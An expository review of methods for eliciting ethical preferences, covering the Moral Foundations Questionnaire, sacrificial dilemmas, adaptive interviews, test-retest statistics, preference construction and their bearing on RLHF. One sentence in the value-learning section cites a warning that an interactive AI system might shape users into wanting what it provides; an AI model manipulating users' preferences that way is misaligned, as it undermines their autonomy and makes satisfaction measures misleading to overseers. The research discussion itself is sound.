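# Questionnaires, simple moral dilemmas and dynamic methods for eliciting ethical preferences

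## What is being elicited and how a method can be judged

Ethical preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they think is right, fair or good. Moral psychologists use it to study how people make moral judgments, health planners to set priorities for treatment, and AI researchers to give software a record of human values to act on. Most use one of two formats. A questionnaire is a fixed set of general statements or value descriptions that people rate on a scale. A simple dilemma is a short hypothetical case with a few fixed options, usually two. A smaller group of researchers uses dynamic elicitation, in which a person's earlier answers change the later questions or the record of that person's values. It is far from obvious that all three methods elicit the same thing, though researchers often treat them as if they do.

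### General views and single verdicts

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a health district that asks its doctors whether medical resources should be spread equitably across all hospitals or go wherever they will treat the most patients. A doctor who answers "equitably" has expressed an abstract ethical preference, which is a view about a general principle or about how a whole policy should behave. If the same doctor has to choose between two patients for one bed, they may well choose the patient who will benefit more, which is a judgment about a single case.

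The two answers need not conflict, since the verdict may depend on a detail that was missing from the policy question. But some things people care about in a policy are patterns across cases, which no single case contains. Someone might accept every individual decision that favours a younger patient over an older one and still object to a rule under which nobody over sixty ever receives a kidney.

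Economists and philosophers also sort preferences by where the evidence for them comes from. A stated preference is what a person says, a revealed preference is what their choices show, and an idealized preference is what they would want if fully informed and rational. Choosing which hypothetical patient gets a kidney expresses only a stated preference, because nobody receives a kidney. Real choices are not automatically better evidence. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that people's circumstances constrain what they do, and that an act may reflect a trade-off with some other value. For ethical questions, there is also little real behaviour to check people's statements against, since very few people ever allocate an organ, for example. Idealized preferences cannot be observed, though methods that supply information or time to reflect are attempts to get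 closer to them.

### One concern in three formats

A questionnaire item about fairness in sharing a scarce good might read, "A scarce treatment should go to whoever will gain most from it, even if the same groups then keep missing out." People rate it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the best-known instrument of this type, respondents similarly rate their agreement with general moral statements. Such an item addresses the principle directly, but respondents have to imagine the cases themselves, and one may think of kidneys while another thinks of flu vaccine. A rating of 5 also doesn't show how large the gain must be before it outweighs the exclusion.

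As a simple dilemma, the same concern becomes a choice between two patients when only one kidney is available. Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has no dependants. Patient B would gain 10 years and has one. Who should receive it? This is a pairwise comparison, a question that asks which of two options should be preferred. It is also a forced choice if the respondent cannot report indifference or indecision. Boerstler and colleagues used pairs of this kind in their study of kidney allocation. Psychologists have more often used sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person to save several others, and so offer a choice between acting and not acting rather than between two actions. Boerstler and colleagues cite brain studies in which the two kinds of question engaged different processes, so they doubt that findings about one apply to the other.

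An adaptive exchange would ask what matters to a person before presenting a dilemma. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used this approach in interviews about kidney allocation. The interviewers first asked each participant, in open questions, which facts about a patient should count and which should not, then went through further features one by one. They then picked two features the participant had called relevant and described two patients who differed only in those, with one feature favouring patient A and the other patient B. A person who had named life expectancy and dependants might thus face exactly the dilemma above, but based on their own criteria. An interviewer could go further and, if the person chooses A, reduce A's advantage from ten years to three in the next pair to find where the choice changes. The interviewer could then ask whether a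 hospital should follow the resulting rule every time, including for patients who would always lose under it.

That last question returns to the abstract preference, now that the person has considered the cases. The drawbacks are that no two people answer the same questions, which makes their answers harder to compare, and that whoever picks the next question can steer the person without meaning to.

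### Three tests of a method

Researchers have to judge a method indirectly because they have no record of a person's true view of fairness to check the answers against. Three tests recur in the literature.

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores when the same people answer the same instrument twice. The usual statistic, Pearson's r, runs from −1 to +1, and psychologists often accept about 0.70 as adequate. But r can be badly misleading, because it can equal 1 even when every answer has changed. Suppose five people rate the fairness item 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a month later rate it 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The person who was neutral at 4 now agrees with the statement, but r is exactly 1 because the order of the five people and the gaps between them are the same. Answers of 1, 3, 5 and 7 followed by 1, 2, 3 and 4 also give an r of 1, although the person who mildly agreed at 5 now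 mildly disagrees at 3. As *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability* explains, r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, whatever its slope.

The usual remedy is an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which falls when the whole group drifts. *From metric to model*, a guide to building predictive systems from consumer data, recommends it over Pearson's r for this reason. In the example of the five people it is 0.83, still good by that guide's benchmarks, but a drift of two points instead of one would lower it to 0.56. How much the drift matters depends on the purpose. If the aim is to rank people by how much they care about equity, a stable order is enough, a point that *Reliability and validity of four cognitive interpretation bias measures* makes about psychological scales in general. A stable order is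 not enough to find out whether people accept a policy.

A low correlation can also mislead. Suppose nine of ten people answer 6 and one answers 7, and on the retest a different person answers 7. The correlation is −0.11, even though eight people gave the same answer both times and the other two moved by only one point. When almost everyone agrees, people's answers differ too little for a correlation to show how consistent they are. When the same person answers a dilemma many times, a more direct measure is response stability, the share of times that the person gives their most frequent answer.

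Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is said to measure. An instrument can produce repeatable answers and still lack it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people rating chatbot replies for helpfulness. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If both rate consistently, retesting won't reveal that they are judging different things. "Fair" is also ambiguous, since it can mean equal shares, shares by need, or the same rule for everyone.

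Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) measured the effect of wording in an experiment reported in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*. Participants put ten life values in order of importance twice within minutes. Some saw the same labels both times. For others, the label changed from a general name such as "benevolence" to examples of it ("helpful, honest, forgiving"), or the reverse. Agreement between a person's two rankings averaged 0.55 with constant labels and 0.31 with changed ones, on a scale from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (identical order). Earlier work in 21 countries had validated the examples as representative of the general names, so the two kinds of label were about as close to synonyms as value research offers.

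Held-out prediction is a test in which a model fitted to some of a person's answers predicts answers it has not seen. For example, a researcher might fit a model to forty of someone's choices about who should receive a kidney, have it predict the next twenty, and count how many it gets right. AI researchers like the test because it yields a number and needs no theory of fairness. That number has to be compared with a baseline, since ninety per cent accuracy means little if nearly everybody makes the same choices in those cases. The person's own inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. According to *Preferences as fairness judgments*, on a strictly behaviourist reading a fitted value function is only a regularity that predicts choices, like a formula for the path of a falling leaf, and has no normative standing. A model could predict every choice a doctor makes between patients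 without showing whether the doctor would endorse the rule it had found. A harder test, and one more relevant to abstract preferences, would fit the model to the doctor's choices in single cases and have it predict the doctor's answer about a general policy.

### From choices to weights

Most methods that learn from pairwise comparisons need a rule that connects a choice to some underlying score. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing an option grows with the difference between the two options' scores. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of patients A and B, then

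P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. To make the scores depend on the patients' features, researchers multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. Suppose a person's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependant, so that one dependant counts as much as five years. Patient A, with 20 years and no dependants, scores 2.0. Patient B, with 10 years and one dependant, scores 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. For this difference of 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62, that the person will choose A.

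In practice the researcher observes the choices and has to infer the weights. A single choice of A is only weak evidence that this person gives more weight to ten extra years than to one dependant, and the inference could be wrong, because someone with these weights picks B 38% of the time. Even knowing that the person picks A exactly 62% of the time would not determine the weights, because quite different people would pick A at that rate, as the table shows for three of them.

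| Weight per life-year | Weight per dependant | Chance of choosing 20 years and no dependants over 10 years and one dependant | Chance of choosing 10 years and one dependant over 10 years and no dependants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 62% | 82% |

The person in the top row does not care about dependants at all, and the person in the bottom row cares about them a great deal, but their answers differ only on the other question, which holds life-years constant. A major purpose of adaptive methods is to choose questions that separate such people, and there are a great many possible questions. The simpler of the two kidney surveys by Boerstler and colleagues described patients by four features with three values each, which makes 81 possible patients and 3,240 pairs. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that the possible comparisons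 are infinite, so anyone who selects a few of them is already relying on a theory of what values are and how they fit together.

The size of the weights reflects how consistently a person chooses as well as what the person cares about. Doubling both weights leaves the exchange rate at five years per dependant but raises the 62% to 73%. A researcher who pools many people's answers also cannot tell whether individuals are undecided or firmly disagree with each other, because half the people always choosing A and half always choosing B looks the same as everyone tossing a coin. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) raises this problem about an earlier project that fitted one set of patient scores to everybody's pooled choices, although the survey answers had varied greatly.

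Even if we knew a person's weights exactly, we would not know the reasons behind them. A heavy weight on life-years is equally consistent with wanting to maximise total benefit and with thinking that the young are owed a chance at a full life, but people who hold these two views would disagree about many policies.

### Stored values and constructed ones

All of this arithmetic assumes that there are weights to find. Baruch Fischhoff questioned that assumption in his 1991 essay *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* He observed that the fields which elicit values start from very different assumptions about what there is to elicit, and so run different risks of reading too much or too little into the answers.

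One view is that people already hold a value and look it up when asked, so their answer reports it with some error. The other view, called preference construction, is that people often build a preference while answering. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) introduces this idea with a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them, an example Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used before.

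Slovic presents evidence that equivalent ways of asking produce opposite answers. In one study people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life saved. Other groups saw the same problem with one of its four numbers missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply a choice. For example, someone who filled in less than $55 million as the cost of the more expensive programme would have to reject it at its actual cost of $55 million. Only 4% of the choices inferred in this way favoured the programme that saved more lives. Slovic reports the explanation that a direct choice encourages people to take the option that is better on the most important attribute, which is easy to justify, while filling in a number makes them trade lives against money. A dilemma and a rating scale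 may differ in much the same way.

Economists suspected that the experiments were sloppy, and David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit a related finding about gambles, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They tested thirteen possible flaws, including the chance that participants behaved oddly because psychologists were running the study, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This doesn't settle the original dispute, because those markets could have either uncovered a consistent preference or trained people to have one. Moral views are rarely subject to such conditions, since people don't lose money for holding incompatible opinions about fairness.

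The two views differ on what to do when answers change. If values are stored, a changed answer is either an error or a real change of mind, and researchers can reduce error by asking more often, averaging the answers and improving the wording. If the preference arises in the answering, the average only summarizes answers across the circumstances in which people happened to be asked. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter by Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, warns that where people do not know what they want, "the method becomes the message." Researchers can still judge the procedure. Slovic quotes an earlier paper on environmental valuation which held that survey designers should work as architects, building a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists, uncovering what is already there.

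A well-known survey result shows how hard it is to say which answer reflects a person's real preference. The forum post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes a 1950 survey in which 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. When the survey asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union beforehand, 73% agreed. The post calls such values underdetermined because most people believed to some extent in both a free press and national security, and the opening question drew their attention to one of them. This sensible reading makes the contrast between stored and constructed preferences less stark, since people already held the relevant beliefs even if they had not yet formed a view on the question.

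The data of Liang and colleagues also suggest a mixture. When participants ranked ten values twice, the value they had put sixth changed rank in 81% of cases, compared with 54% for the value they had put first. Both figures are inflated because a third of the participants saw new labels the second time. People seem to know which values they care about most and least better than they know the order of those in between. With constant labels, agreement between the two occasions rose from 0.55 to 0.82 when participants repeatedly picked the most and least important value from short lists instead of ranking all ten. Some of what looks like construction of preferences is therefore error introduced by the ranking method.

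Ghafouri and colleagues add a case that neither view covers well, the non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no view and replies because a reply is expected. In one dataset of chatbot ratings, the same person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Calling this a non-attitude is partly a judgement about the content, since a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. The distinction still matters because someone who picks A in three contexts out of four may have a weak preference worth recording, whereas the three scores for "Hello" reflect no preference to record.

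### Why value learning needs the answers

Value learning means inferring what people value from their answers or behaviour so that an AI system can act on it. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every case such a system will meet, so developers collect human judgements on a sample of cases and train a model to extend them to the rest. The most common version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate a chatbot's replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to score well with the second model. Researchers who want software to help allocate kidneys or steer cars collect pairwise moral choices for the same purpose and, as Boerstler and colleagues complain, almost always ask each person only once. Flaws in the answers pass into the system. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from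 a dataset on harmful requests, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of the requests, because inconsistent raters also tended to be more permissive. It is still unclear whether removing such raters produces a better model.

Preference construction makes the problem worse, because the system may be the one asking the questions. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) accepts that preferences form through reflection and uses dialogue with a language model to help people reflect and put their values into words. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if interaction with a system helps to form what people want, a high rate of satisfied preferences does not show whether the system respects its users or has taught them to want what it provides.

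## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire and agreement with general statements

Psychologists have used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) in hundreds of studies to ask people about general moral principles. It is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that cultures build their different moralities on a few intuitions available to people everywhere.

### From thirty ratings to five scores

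Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) has two parts. In the first, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One consideration is whether somebody was treated differently from other people. In the second part, people rate their agreement with moral statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement is that it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing.

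Each part has three items for each of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity covers disgust, chastity and what God would approve of. A person's score for a foundation is the sum of six ratings, so it runs from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. Two extra items don't count towards any score. In one of them, respondents rate how much it matters to right and wrong whether someone was good at maths. A high rating suggests that the respondent isn't paying attention.

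Because the score is a sum, people with opposed views can get the same score. Suppose one person rates the three fairness considerations 3, 4 and 4, strongly agrees that laws should above all treat everyone fairly (5), gives 4 to a statement about the importance of justice, and strongly rejects the statement about inheritance (0). Another person answers the same six items 3, 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4. Both score 20, close to the moderate average, but they would probably vote in opposite ways on an inheritance tax.

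The developers meant the second part to supply judgments tied to a context, to complement the general considerations in the first. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects that the statements in the second part are general too. That seems right, since a statement that chastity is a valuable virtue mentions no person or situation. This is not a defect for a study of abstract ethical preferences. The relevance ratings in the first part are less direct evidence of those preferences, because people have to describe how their own moral thinking works and can be wrong about it.

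### Criticism of the five foundations

Adding six ratings together makes sense only if they measure the same thing. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which tests whether answers to the items for one foundation rise and fall together more than they do with the other items. The MFQ has often done badly on this test. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found that all the existing models of its structure fitted poorly. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and got a much better fit once their model allowed for the two kinds of item. A rating therefore partly reflects the format of the question, as well as its moral content.

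Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, object to the MFQ's content as well. They argue that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and that the MFQ has no foundation for family duties, reciprocity, bravery or property. Its only statement about property is the one on inheritance, which counts towards fairness. Their data from four studies did not support the five foundations, but they were comparing the MFQ with their own questionnaire and so had a stake in the result.

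Comparisons between countries require a stricter condition called measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of concern give the same answers wherever they live. If Iranians and Americans who care equally about purity rate an item differently, a gap between the national averages may come from the item. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, a description of the people psychologists usually study.) A test in 27 countries found that a 20-item short form of the questionnaire could not support such comparisons. In Iran, the answers did not fit the five-part structure, and researchers had trouble translating an item about acts being wrong because they are unnatural. A British study found that two broad factors, compassion and traditionalism, might account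 for the answers better than five.

The short form may be responsible for some of this. A Dutch validation study, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, advises researchers to stop using it and notes that the theory's proponents consider four items per foundation too few. However, another study found the same five-part structure in Western and non-Western samples. Atari and colleagues, whose team includes two of the MFQ's developers, give this finding little weight because the study divided the world into only two groups. They concede that critics were right about the neglect of equality. They leave open whether the failures abroad show that the theory generalizes badly or only that the questionnaire does, since the questionnaire's developers had not drawn on several cultures when they wrote the items.

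### What the revised questionnaire changed

They responded with a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. They wrote 116 candidate statements and cut them to 36 in successive rounds, first with participants from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and then with others from 19 more countries.

| | MFQ | MFQ-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scored items | 30 | 36 |
| Kinds of item | Relevance ratings and agreement ratings | Statements only |
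| Rating scale | 0 to 5 | 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well) |
| Foundations | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | Care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority, purity |
| Score for each foundation | Sum of six ratings | Average of six ratings |

The team dropped the relevance items because they made the scores less coherent and because some researchers had been using only that half of the questionnaire. Survey specialists had also warned the team about agree-disagree scales.

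The main change in substance was to split fairness into equality, which is concern for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which is the idea that people should be rewarded in line with their merit or contribution. When the team tested the old statement that laws should treat everyone fairly, it did not clearly belong to either, which suggests that people had been agreeing with it for different reasons. The new scores support treating the two as largely separate concerns. Across the 19 countries, the correlation between them averaged only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

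In other respects the new version is further from abstract ethical preferences than the old one. All six equality items are about money, rewards or resources, so a doctor who wants care spread evenly across hospitals but has no objection to unequal incomes could score low on equality. Roughly a quarter of the 36 items describe feelings, such as being upset by people who have no loyalty to their country. The team deliberately included many such items because in their theory moral judgment is mostly fast and intuitive. But someone can be upset by disloyalty and still think nobody has a duty to be loyal. People also use the rating scale to describe themselves, much as they do on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, where they rate how closely they resemble a person in a short sketch.

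The statistics improved, though not everywhere. The six-part structure held up across the 19 countries, with a fit index of 0.896 on a scale where 1 is perfect, just under the 0.90 that researchers often require. Items for the same foundation were answered consistently, with reliability coefficients between 0.73 and 0.95, but these coefficients describe a single sitting and do not measure whether a person would give the same answers later. Purity remained the weak point. The team's standard allowed no more than 25% of an item set's parameters to differ between countries, but for purity 39.5% of one type did, so the team advises caution in comparing national averages on it. Musa, Müller and Hopp have registered a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people.

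### Do people get the same score twice?

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) compares two sets of test-retest correlations for the original MFQ. Graham and colleagues, who developed the questionnaire, reported higher correlations than Curry's group did.

| Foundation | Graham and colleagues | Curry and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 |
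| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.82 implies that when two people are picked at random, the one who scored higher the first time also scores higher the second time in about 81% of cases. With a correlation of 0.46, this happens in about 65% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A single score is therefore weak evidence about which of two people cares more about fairness when the correlation is as low as 0.46.

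It is hard to say why the second set is lower, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list the coefficients without the samples or the gaps between sessions, and a longer gap would normally reduce them. The ranking of the foundations is more informative, since purity is the most stable in both studies and fairness the least. Purity's coefficients may be high partly because people differ so much on chastity and religion, and larger differences between people raise a correlation. Fairness could be low because people understood the word differently on different occasions, though a correlation can't show the cause.

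Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also note that the usual threshold of 0.70 is only a convention. They find it difficult to say whether a correlation below it means that people lack stable moral values or that psychologists should stop drawing conclusions about individuals. A low correlation also does not distinguish people who reconsidered and changed their minds from people who answered carelessly. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared MFQ items, items from Curry's questionnaire and sacrificial dilemmas on three measures of stability and found that all three performed about equally well, so low stability should not be blamed on the generality of the statements alone.

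### A form that reversed people's answers

People might give the same answers each time without being very attached to them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a trick from stage magic. They recruited 160 people aged 17 to 69 who were walking through a park. Each volunteer rated 12 statements on a clipboard form, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). For 81 of them, the statements were general principles, for example that a society should put its citizens' personal integrity above their welfare. The other 79 rated concrete issues from the Swedish news that were instances of the same principles. One was whether the law should forbid large-scale government surveillance of e-mail and internet traffic as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

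The researchers had put some of the first page's statements on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a volunteer folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed behind, exposing reversed versions of the statements underneath. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had given an 8 to a statement that government surveillance should be forbidden now saw that 8 beside a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked the volunteer to read three of the statements aloud, two of them reversed, and to explain the ratings. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter also asked the volunteer to confirm the view their rating appeared to express ("so you do agree that...?").

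Volunteers detected fewer than half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong, and 69% accepted at least one of their two. People who noticed usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and hardly anyone suspected the form. The accepted reversals moved people by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so they were not confined to lukewarm opinions. People were more likely to detect reversals of stronger ratings, but 31.4% of reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was 1 or 9.

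Three raters read transcripts of the explanations, with all mention of the rating's direction removed, and estimated each speaker's position. All three agreed that 53% of the volunteers argued clearly for the opposite of their original position at least once. The raters' estimates correlated at 0.71 with the reversed position for accepted reversals, and at 0.59 with the volunteers' ratings for unaltered statements. So people defended the false answers at least as clearly as the true ones.

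Hall and colleagues had expected general principles to be easier to reverse, because a general statement leaves room for exceptions. The difference was small. Volunteers noticed 33.8% of the reversed principles at the time, compared with 48.6% of the reversed issues. Including reversals that people reported only in the debriefing brought the totals to 44.4% and 50.0%. Politically active volunteers were especially good at noticing changes to current issues, and no difference remained after the researchers controlled for this. People had also rated the principles just as far from neutral as the issues. Concreteness alone seems to do little to help people notice a reversal, although familiarity with a controversy may help.

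### Inattention, politeness and memory

The procedure and results count against the obvious explanation that volunteers missed the changed statements because they had skimmed the form. Everyone read the reversed statement aloud, heard the experimenter restate the view and then had to find reasons for it. The time people spent on the form did not predict whether they noticed the change. Their explanations of unaltered statements generally fitted their ratings, so most of them can't have been answering at random. Some may still have misread a statement the first time, in which case the reversed version was closer to their real opinion. Detection rates did not differ between the statements within each set, so no statement seems to have been especially confusing.

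Other volunteers might have noticed the change and kept quiet out of politeness. The researchers tried to make corrections easy by saying that there was no time limit, that they had no moral or political agenda and that they would not judge anyone's opinions. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions, and finally demonstrated the trick and asked whether the person had suspected anything like it. By then, anyone embarrassed about having argued against their own opinion had a good reason to say yes, so if anything, this procedure probably overstates how many people noticed. It doesn't rule out a subtler social effect, in which people defend a position in conversation that they would have dropped in private. Testing for that effect would require a version of the experiment without an interviewer.

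Poor memory is harder to dismiss, since few people could recall a dozen ratings. But someone with a settled view of surveillance does not need to remember the 8. They should see that they disagree when they read that the government should be permitted to monitor everyone's e-mail. More likely, many volunteers saw some merit on both sides, as Americans in the 1950 survey did with press freedom and national security, and took the mark on the page as evidence of what they had decided. Forgetting the rating would then matter because their view was not firm.

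The experiment doesn't show that these people would have changed their answers without the trick, and many might have given much the same ratings on an ordinary retest. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to call the original opinions unreal, because that would imply that half the Swedish population has no articulated attitude to the most prominent moral issues of the day. But the results do undermine two common safeguards, asking people to explain their ratings and asking how strong their convictions are. An explanation is a weak check if people can explain a rating they never gave, and volunteers who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at spotting the reversals.

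### Named values and scenarios

A general term can also hide a view that people do hold. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, found this in pilot work for a survey of Sri Lankan values in Sinhala, Tamil and English. When asked directly how important "political freedom" was, many people chose answers such as "not very important". People endorsed it more strongly when a question described a situation involving political freedom. The researchers concluded that the term was unfamiliar and that people had not rejected the value, so the researchers used scenarios more for abstract ideas.

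That reading is plausible, and it fits Liang and colleagues' finding that people rank values less consistently when examples replace the labels. However, the researchers give no figures for the pilot, and people may agree with a scenario because of its particular details. Someone may sympathize with a particular person whom the police have silenced and still rank political freedom below security or a steady income. Both answers could be accurate, since sympathy in one case does not determine a person's general priorities.

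The main survey, with 205 respondents, suggests that better wording did not fully solve the problem. It mixed direct questions with scenarios, but political freedom still received only 43% endorsement. Endorsement also differed widely between closely related values. Accountability received 92% and anti-corruption 8%, while non-violence received 91% and peace 32%. It seems unlikely that Sri Lankans want accountable officials but don't mind corrupt ones. Muthugala and colleagues caution that the gaps show how people responded to these particular questions and do not directly measure how important each value is in society.

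The wording mattered because the survey results determined which values went into a dataset for training language models. The team kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed and generated about 150,000 training examples from news stories to illustrate them. Political freedom, democracy, anti-corruption and peace did not reach that threshold, so none of the examples are labelled with them.

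### Where general statements work well

Questionnaires are better suited to comparing groups than to pinning down one person's view, because random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in an average. With 200 people in a group, the uncertainty in the group's mean (its standard error) is only about 7% of the typical spread between individuals. Atari's team could therefore learn something about each of 19 countries by surveying about 200 people in each, 3,902 in total, in a month. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that in the MFQ-2 data, conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality, and liberals on care and equality. Religious people scored higher on equality, loyalty, authority and purity. Larger samples don't help where people in different cultures interpret an item differently, and even this study reached only people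 with enough education to complete an online survey.

The format is also broad and easy to administer. Thirty-six short statements cover six concerns, and respondents don't need to have a dilemma explained to them. Atari and colleagues cite studies that link scores on the original MFQ to voting and charitable giving, not only to other questionnaire answers. In another study they cite, the scores predicted people's positions on contested political issues even after controlling for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics, which would not be possible if the ratings were mostly noise.

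The greatest advantage of a questionnaire for eliciting abstract ethical preferences is that it can present the principle itself. One MFQ-2 item is the statement that people who work towards a common goal should share the rewards equally, even if some worked harder. A researcher who had only respondents' choices between individual workers would have to infer whether they agree with this principle. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale applies the same approach to a single moral theory.

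That item is unusual because it contains a conflict between values. Most statements concern one value at a time, so respondents can agree with all of them without choosing between values. The weak positive correlation between equality and proportionality suggests that many people do not treat the two as opposites. Someone who averages 4 out of 5 on both evidently cares about both, but the scores don't show how much of one they would give up for the other. A hospital that had to choose between equal access and rewarding past donors could not use these scores to decide.

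## Six life-or-death dilemmas asked again after a week

A sacrificial dilemma forces a kind of trade-off that most questionnaire items leave out, because nobody can both spare the one person and save the five. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people make the same choice when asked twice. They recruited 461 people online, nearly all British, and analysed the answers of the 288 who came back after six to eight days and passed an attention check in both sessions.

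Each participant read six short stories in which an agent can cause one death to save five lives. In Shark, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards one other swimmer. In Gas, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Footbridge is the well-known case of pushing a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway railway car. In Transplant, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient during a routine operation and give the organs to five others. In Expedition, a hostage can cut a fellow hostage's throat in exchange for a guard's help in escaping, and in Baby, a mother hiding from soldiers can smother her crying child. The victims in Expedition and Baby will die even if the agent does nothing.

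Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "neither". For the second session, the researchers renamed the agents so that participants would be less likely to recognise the stories, but showed each participant the stories in the same order as before.

### How many answers changed

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted four kinds of change. A shift is any change in a rating. A reversal is a shift across the midpoint, such as from 3 (favouring the act) to 6 (opposing it). An adoption is a move off the midpoint to either side, and a rejection is a move onto it.

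| Dilemma | Correlation between sessions | Ratings that shifted | Ratings that reversed | Average size of a reversal (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 3.43 |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 3.39 |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 3.40 |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 4.55 |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 3.22 |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 3.35 |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 3.56 |

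Of every 100 ratings, 51 stayed the same and 24 changed but stayed on the same side of the scale. Another 14 reversed, 6 were adoptions and 5 were rejections, so a quarter of the ratings ended in a different category (for, against or neither). The reversals averaged more than three and a half points, so they were not just small shifts around the midpoint. The smallest possible reversal is two points, from 3 to 5 or back.

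The reversals seem to have been spread across many participants rather than produced mostly by a few careless ones. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% of people would reverse on none of the six, 40% on one and 20% on two or more. The actual figures were 46%, 33% and 21%.

Transplant had the fewest shifts and reversals, yet its correlation was among the lowest. Most people probably gave the surgeon a 6 or a 7 both times, and such wide agreement can lower a correlation. Baby had the highest correlation, although half its ratings shifted. Judging by the counts of changed answers, people seem more settled about murdering a patient for organs than about smothering a baby, though ranking the dilemmas by correlation alone would give the opposite order.

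### One correlation, two readings

In an earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) asked 122 adults in two sessions, at least eight days apart, whether five acts in sacrificial dilemmas were appropriate. The overall correlation between the sessions was also 0.66. Helzer and colleagues took this as evidence that people's judgments were highly consistent, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see the same number as a possible problem.

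The two figures measure different things. Helzer's team averaged each person's yes-or-no answers and then correlated the averages. Someone who approved of diverting only the gas one week and only the shark the next would have the same average both times. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings for each dilemma separately and then combined the six results, so such changes lower their correlation.

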